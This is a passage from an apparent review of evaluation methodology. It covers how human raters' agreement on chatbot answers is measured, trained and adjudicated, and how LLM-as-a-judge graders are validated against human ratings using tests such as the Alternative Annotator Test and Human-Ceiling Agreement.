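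The 2022 study used the same formula to score individual answers. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, so each comparison takes little work to collect. But the pairs are not independent. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were, the model they were training overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely.

The scores have no fixed zero, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to all three chatbots' scores would not change any prediction. The 2022 study gave answers written by its own contractors an average score of 0 by convention.

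This is why a ranking can't show whether an answer is correct. Suppose raters compare Answer 9 with a reply that says to measure to the outermost edge of the building, which is also wrong. They might all vote for Answer 9 because it is clearer. A comparison of two correct answers could produce the same result. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar overall win rates in mathematics (66.1% and 63.8%) because, according to the paper, both had failed some of the hard questions. GPT-4 still did significantly better when raters compared the two directly. Adding a "both are wrong" option would recover some of the missing information about correctness, and asking for a separate verdict on each answer would recover more.

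### Training the raters

Raters can agree more in any of these formats if they practice first. In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication*, two dental specialists scored 20 practice answers to make sure they understood the criteria the same way. The researchers left those answers out of the analysis. On the 160 real answers, kappa was between 0.78 and 0.85.

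Practice can also reveal problems in the instructions. The three raters in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), who compared research ideas, practiced on eight cases. Their comments led the researchers to describe each grade more concretely, add options for ties and invalid items, and tighten the rules on using outside material. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend defining every grade and giving an example of an answer that deserves it. Huynh and colleagues cite work by Wu and Quinn in which concrete examples made raters more accurate, specifically when they lacked knowledge of the task.

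Some teams repeat the training until agreement is high enough. In *Automated Concern Extraction from Textual Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), six people labeled one document at a time, calculated kappa, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines until kappa passed 0.6. The final kappa from this kind of procedure is likely to be too high, because the team stops as soon as it gets a good one. Only agreement on new material shows whether the training worked. Training doesn't always work; the psychiatrists who practiced together for 90 minutes still had ICCs below 0.3.

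### Settling disagreements

After the raters finish, researchers often need one final grade for each answer. Deciding that grade is called adjudication. Henkel and colleagues had a third teacher cast the deciding vote. In *DRBench Pro*, a third annotator reread the relevant passages before deciding, which takes longer but is more likely to catch a mistake.

A study can save money by adjudicating only the largest disagreements. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 responses from 0 to 24 and gave different totals to 125 of them. Most of these totals differed by only a point or two, so the researchers averaged them. A third rater decided the 18 largest disagreements, of 3 to 8 points. None of these methods would catch an error that both original raters missed, so it helps to also send the adjudicator a random sample of the answers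 on which those raters agreed.

Researchers should calculate agreement before anyone discusses or adjudicates the grades. Siledar and colleagues report that average alpha rose from 0.50 in the first round to 0.80 in the second. Between the rounds, the three raters discussed every case in which two of them differed by two or more points, until all three were within one point of each other. This removed every large disagreement, so alpha was bound to rise even if the raters were no more reliable on their own. The first-round figure of 0.50 is the better guide to how closely three similar people would agree without discussion.

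The same rule would apply to Answers 4 and 9 in the table of ten. C might raise the grade for Answer 4 from 2 to 3. For Answer 9, A might persuade C that the measurement is wrong, or C might persuade A and B that it hardly matters.

| Outcome for Answer 9 | Grades | Interval alpha for all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of either answer | 1, 2, 4 | 0.56 |
| C accepts that there is an error | 1, 2, 2 | 0.78 |
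| A and B give way to C | 3, 3, 4 | 0.66 |

Discussion may improve the grades, and often will if the specialist can point to the decree. But higher agreement afterwards is not evidence of improvement, because alpha also rises when discussion leads the group to accept a wrong answer.

People also often change their minds when they see another opinion. The 2023 chatbot study sometimes showed raters GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own, and in 34% of those cases they were willing to change their choice. In the 2020 study of summaries, the researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed.

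### When a narrower question measures less

The strongest objection to these formats is that they can raise agreement by asking about less. For the ten answers, merging the grades into "good" (4 or 5) and "not good" (1 to 3) raises observed agreement from 0.40 to 0.73 and Fleiss' kappa from 0.15 to 0.37, even though the raters know no more than before and Rater C still considers Answer 9 good.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people made 50 judgments about whether a language model had corrected an error, using five categories. The paper gives their kappa as 0.54 in one place and 0.45 in another, but merging the categories into two raised it to 0.68. One of the original categories was for answers that had become worse, and a choice between "corrected" and "not corrected" would hide those cases.

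A rubric can have the same weakness even when its criteria are well chosen. Under the Korean rules, an opening counts toward the one-thirtieth only if a circle 50 cm across can pass through it. A chatbot's answer could meet all four criteria in the fire-safety rubric and still wrongly tell the owner to count every small vent. Raters would all give it 10 out of 10. Adding the criterion "makes no other false statement" would fix this, but raters would again have to check the whole answer for errors and would probably disagree more.

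That loss of agreement is worth accepting when a missed error could hurt someone. Laypeople can check the points in the reference, which leaves a specialist more time for whatever the reference doesn't cover. Pairwise comparison is then useful for choosing among the answers that pass.

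## Human agreement as the standard for automated graders

Language models now do much of the grading of chatbot answers, and researchers now also use agreement figures, calculated on a sample of human ratings, to show that an automated grader can replace human raters. The main reason for switching is cost. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), which tested chatbots for Rwanda's community health workers, researchers paid clinicians $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of the country's roughly 60,000 such workers would cost over $13 million a year. An automated grader can do the same job for 12 cents an answer or less.

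### The usual check

To validate a model as a grader, researchers usually have several people rate a sample of answers. They combine the ratings of each answer into one label, such as the median, and have the model grade the same answers. They then calculate kappa, alpha or a correlation between the model's grades and the labels. If the result is about as high as the agreement among the people, they conclude that the model is as good as a human rater.

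Some studies don't compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), people and five models rated whether the parts of each theme in 70 summaries of employee comments matched, using a three-point scale. Claude 2.1, one of the models, gave the same rating as the human raters 79% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41. The paper calls the models comparable to human raters, but its table of results doesn't show how often people agreed with one another, so a kappa of 0.41 could be close to the human level or far below it.

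Even with the human figure included, the comparison favors the model, because the model is compared with the average of several raters and each person with only one other. Suppose a fourth person, exactly as reliable as A, B and C, graded the ten answers. The consistency ICC for a single rater is 0.55, so this person's grades would have a correlation of about 0.55 with those of any one of the others. Their correlation with the average of all three would be about 0.66 (the square root of 0.55 × 0.79, the single-rater and average ICCs), because averaging cancels out some of the individual errors. If the fourth rater were a language model, the usual check would compare 0.66 with 0.55, so an equally reliable model would look better than a person.

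### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by giving the model and each person the same target. The test works as follows:

1. Set aside one rater, such as A.
2. For each answer, measure how far A's grade is from the other people's grades, and how far the model's grade is from them. For ratings from 1 to 5, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference.
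3. Find the share of answers on which the model is at least as close as A, and the share on which A is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

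The researchers recommend at least three raters and find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose an automated grader gives the ten answers in the table the same grades as the specialist, A, except that it misses the technical error in Answer 9 and gives it a 4.

| Rater set aside | Grader at least as close | Rater at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| A (specialist) | 100% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 60% |
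| C (layperson) | 100% | 60% |

Ten answers are too few for the t-test, but with 100 answers graded in the same pattern, the grader would beat all three people, even with no allowance for cost. It would beat A, the specialist, because A spotted the error in Answer 9 and gave it a 1. B and C gave that answer a 2 and a 4, and the grader's 4 is closer to those grades than A's 1.

Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts as raters where possible, which would help here. For studies with only one expert, they describe a version of the test that treats the expert's grades as correct and tests whether the model or the non-experts come closer to them. The imaginary grader would pass this version too, because it matches A on nine answers out of ten, while B and C each match A on five. Every answer counts equally, so one serious error has little effect on the result.

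The choice of ε can decide whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset with values above 0.3 and failed with values below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts are more expensive. This makes the test most lenient when the raters are experts, which seems the wrong way round for technical answers, where a missed error can do serious harm. They do say that researchers can justify other values, for example by how much harm a mistake would do.

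The paper reports results for the test on ten datasets with six models that are now old, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one wording of the prompt. One pass looks suspicious. People had rated summaries for consistency and given 89% of them a 5. Mistral, a small model, passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, even though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. As with kappa, researchers need to know how common each grade is to interpret the result, and the paper offers a version of the test that gives more weight to rare grades.

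The test also needs raters who have each graded many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if the data show that alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the original alpha). For the ten answers, the limit would be a fall from 0.56 to about 0.52.

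Models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. In simulations, however, a model guessing at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The three psychiatrists' ratings of whether answers made an AI's limits clear would not qualify.

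### Comparing the grader with a held-out human

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) keep the combined label but also score human raters against one. To get a human baseline, they hold out each rater in turn, take the median of the remaining raters' grades for each item, and calculate a single alpha between all the held-out grades and those medians. They compare this baseline with the model's alpha against the median of the whole panel, which is slightly smoother because it includes one more rater.

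They applied this to three published sets of ratings from software engineering: one of short summaries of what code does, one of commit messages (the notes in which programmers describe a change to a program), and one of how readable code is.

| Material | Items | Raters per item | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | 3–12% |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | 45–50% |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | 7% |

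The ranges cover different criteria. The percentages are not comparable between rows because the definition of "contested" depends on the number of raters. A code summary was contested if all three grades differed, and a commit message if its grades were at least two points apart. Contested items and items with milder disagreement together made up more than a third of the items for every criterion.

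The next table shows some of the alphas for the best grader from each original study: GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

| Criterion | Among people | Grader with combined label | Held-out person with combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Commit message says what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
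| Commit message says why | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Every grader falls short when compared with the held-out person, including in the four comparisons not shown here, although the graders in the last two rows do better than people on the usual check. GPT-4's shortfall on explaining why a change was made is only 0.03, and the shortfall for readability is not statistically significant. Even so, the comparison with the held-out person removes the evidence that these models had overtaken human raters.

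Automated graders can still seem to outperform people when items are chosen because human raters disagreed on them. For the content of contested code summaries, alpha was between 0.41 and 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo and about zero for the held-out person. The human figure was bound to be low because the researchers had picked summaries on which the raters disagreed. To see how much this mattered, He and colleagues put a person in the model's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to pick the contested summaries. That person's lead over the other two was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The model's apparent advantage therefore comes from the way the summaries were chosen and is little evidence of its ability.

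Newer models did not consistently agree more closely with the human raters, who were computer science students. On readability, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.17 to 0.19, below Mistral Large's 0.28. These three models are far more capable than Mistral Large, so their standard of readable code may be different from the students' rather than worse, and alpha can't distinguish between the two.

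For studies that need a single score, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for a grader that picks grades at random and 1 for a grader whose grades are as close to people's as people's are to one another. Each item's weight depends on how much closer people's grades are to one another than random grades would be to them. In the table of ten, the grades for Answer 9 are 2 points apart on average, while a grade drawn at random from the thirty would be about 1.8 points from them. Answer 9 would therefore have a weight of zero, and a grader could miss the error in it without lowering its score. He and colleagues recommend publishing the score alongside results for contested items and keeping people to review those items. Human review is essential if disagreement is the only sign of an error.

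### Graders that agree with themselves

Researchers sometimes run an automated grader several times and report how often it gives the same score. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that this consistency can reveal little about the grader's reliability. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

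| Grader | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average excess over human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

A model that overrates an answer will usually overrate it again when it gets the same prompt. Repeating the run can reveal random variation but not a consistent mistake.

These graders are much weaker than the ones most researchers would choose now, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very old model. The human raters' scores also had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is surprisingly high for a 100-point scale. The study is good evidence that a grader's consistency and its agreement with people can differ, but not of how much they differ for current graders.

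The same gap appears with larger models. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five models and six Rwandan clinicians rated chatbots' and other clinicians' answers to health workers' questions on 11 criteria, from 1 to 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa averaged 0.90 between repeated runs of the same model, 0.53 between different models, 0.32 between clinicians, and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. A panel of models can thus look more reliable than a panel of people, even when the models agree with people less than people agree with one another.

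The researchers also compared average scores. They treated a model as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if they were at least 95% sure that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' expected score. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best of the five models, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. A combination of models, weighted to fit the clinicians' scores, met the standard on only five.

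None of the five models found demographic bias in any of about 3,000 answers, although the clinicians thought some had it. Adding more such models to the panel would not have helped, because all five missed the same problem.

But the clinicians' scores were not fully independent. Two clinicians rated each answer, then discussed any scores more than a point apart until they were within one point. The researchers dropped the 18 cases where they couldn't get that close and kept no record of the original scores. The human kappa therefore measures agreement after discussion, and the models had to match negotiated scores that a clinician working alone might not have matched.

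### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Disagreement among people limits how closely any grader can match them. Suppose a grader gave each of the ten answers exactly the average grade that a very large panel would give it. If the raters' errors are independent, its grades would correlate at about 0.74 with a single rater's grades and 0.89 with the average of the three raters' grades. Improving the grader would not be expected to raise these correlations, because the remaining differences come from the raters.

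How often an automated grader can agree with a human expert depends on why the experts disagree with each other. If the 71% agreement among experts in *GDPval* comes from random mistakes, a perfect grader would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time. If it comes from differences in taste on some of the comparisons, no grader could agree with an individual expert more than 71% of the time.

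Neither figure limits how well a grader can judge correctness, because a program can run code and a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of what people think. Suppose an automated grader catches every wrong answer to programming questions by running the code, while people each miss 39% of them, as in the Stack Overflow study. The grader will agree with any one person on about 61% of the wrong answers. If people's misses are independent, two people will agree on only 52%, so the grader looks better than a person. If people all miss the same errors, they always agree, and the grader looks much worse than a person, even though it catches every wrong answer in both cases.

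A grader that matches people closely can also reproduce their mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that for numerical ratings, a grader gets the best possible score on their measure by always giving the average of the human grades. For Answer 9, that average is 2.33, although the answer deserves a 1 if the specialist is right. In the Rwandan study, clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating when a fellow clinician had written the answer. This may partly reflect better answers, but a grader that matched the clinicians perfectly would also reproduce any favoritism. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model might disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth, and that they had no independent definition of a correct answer to check this against.

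Agreement with people is a better guide to correctness when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this with photographs whose labels were known and which people labeled correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This result may not extend to difficult technical answers, because finding a wrong assumption in a physics calculation is much harder than recognizing a cat in a photograph.

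Grades for clarity or tone can usually be checked only against people's opinions, so a held-out human rater is a fair standard. For correctness, researchers can test the grader on answers already known to be right or wrong, and count separately how many wrong answers it accepts and how many right ones it rejects. If Answer 9 is the reply about fire-safety law, a grader that gives it a 4 has failed on that answer, even if most human raters also gave it a 4.
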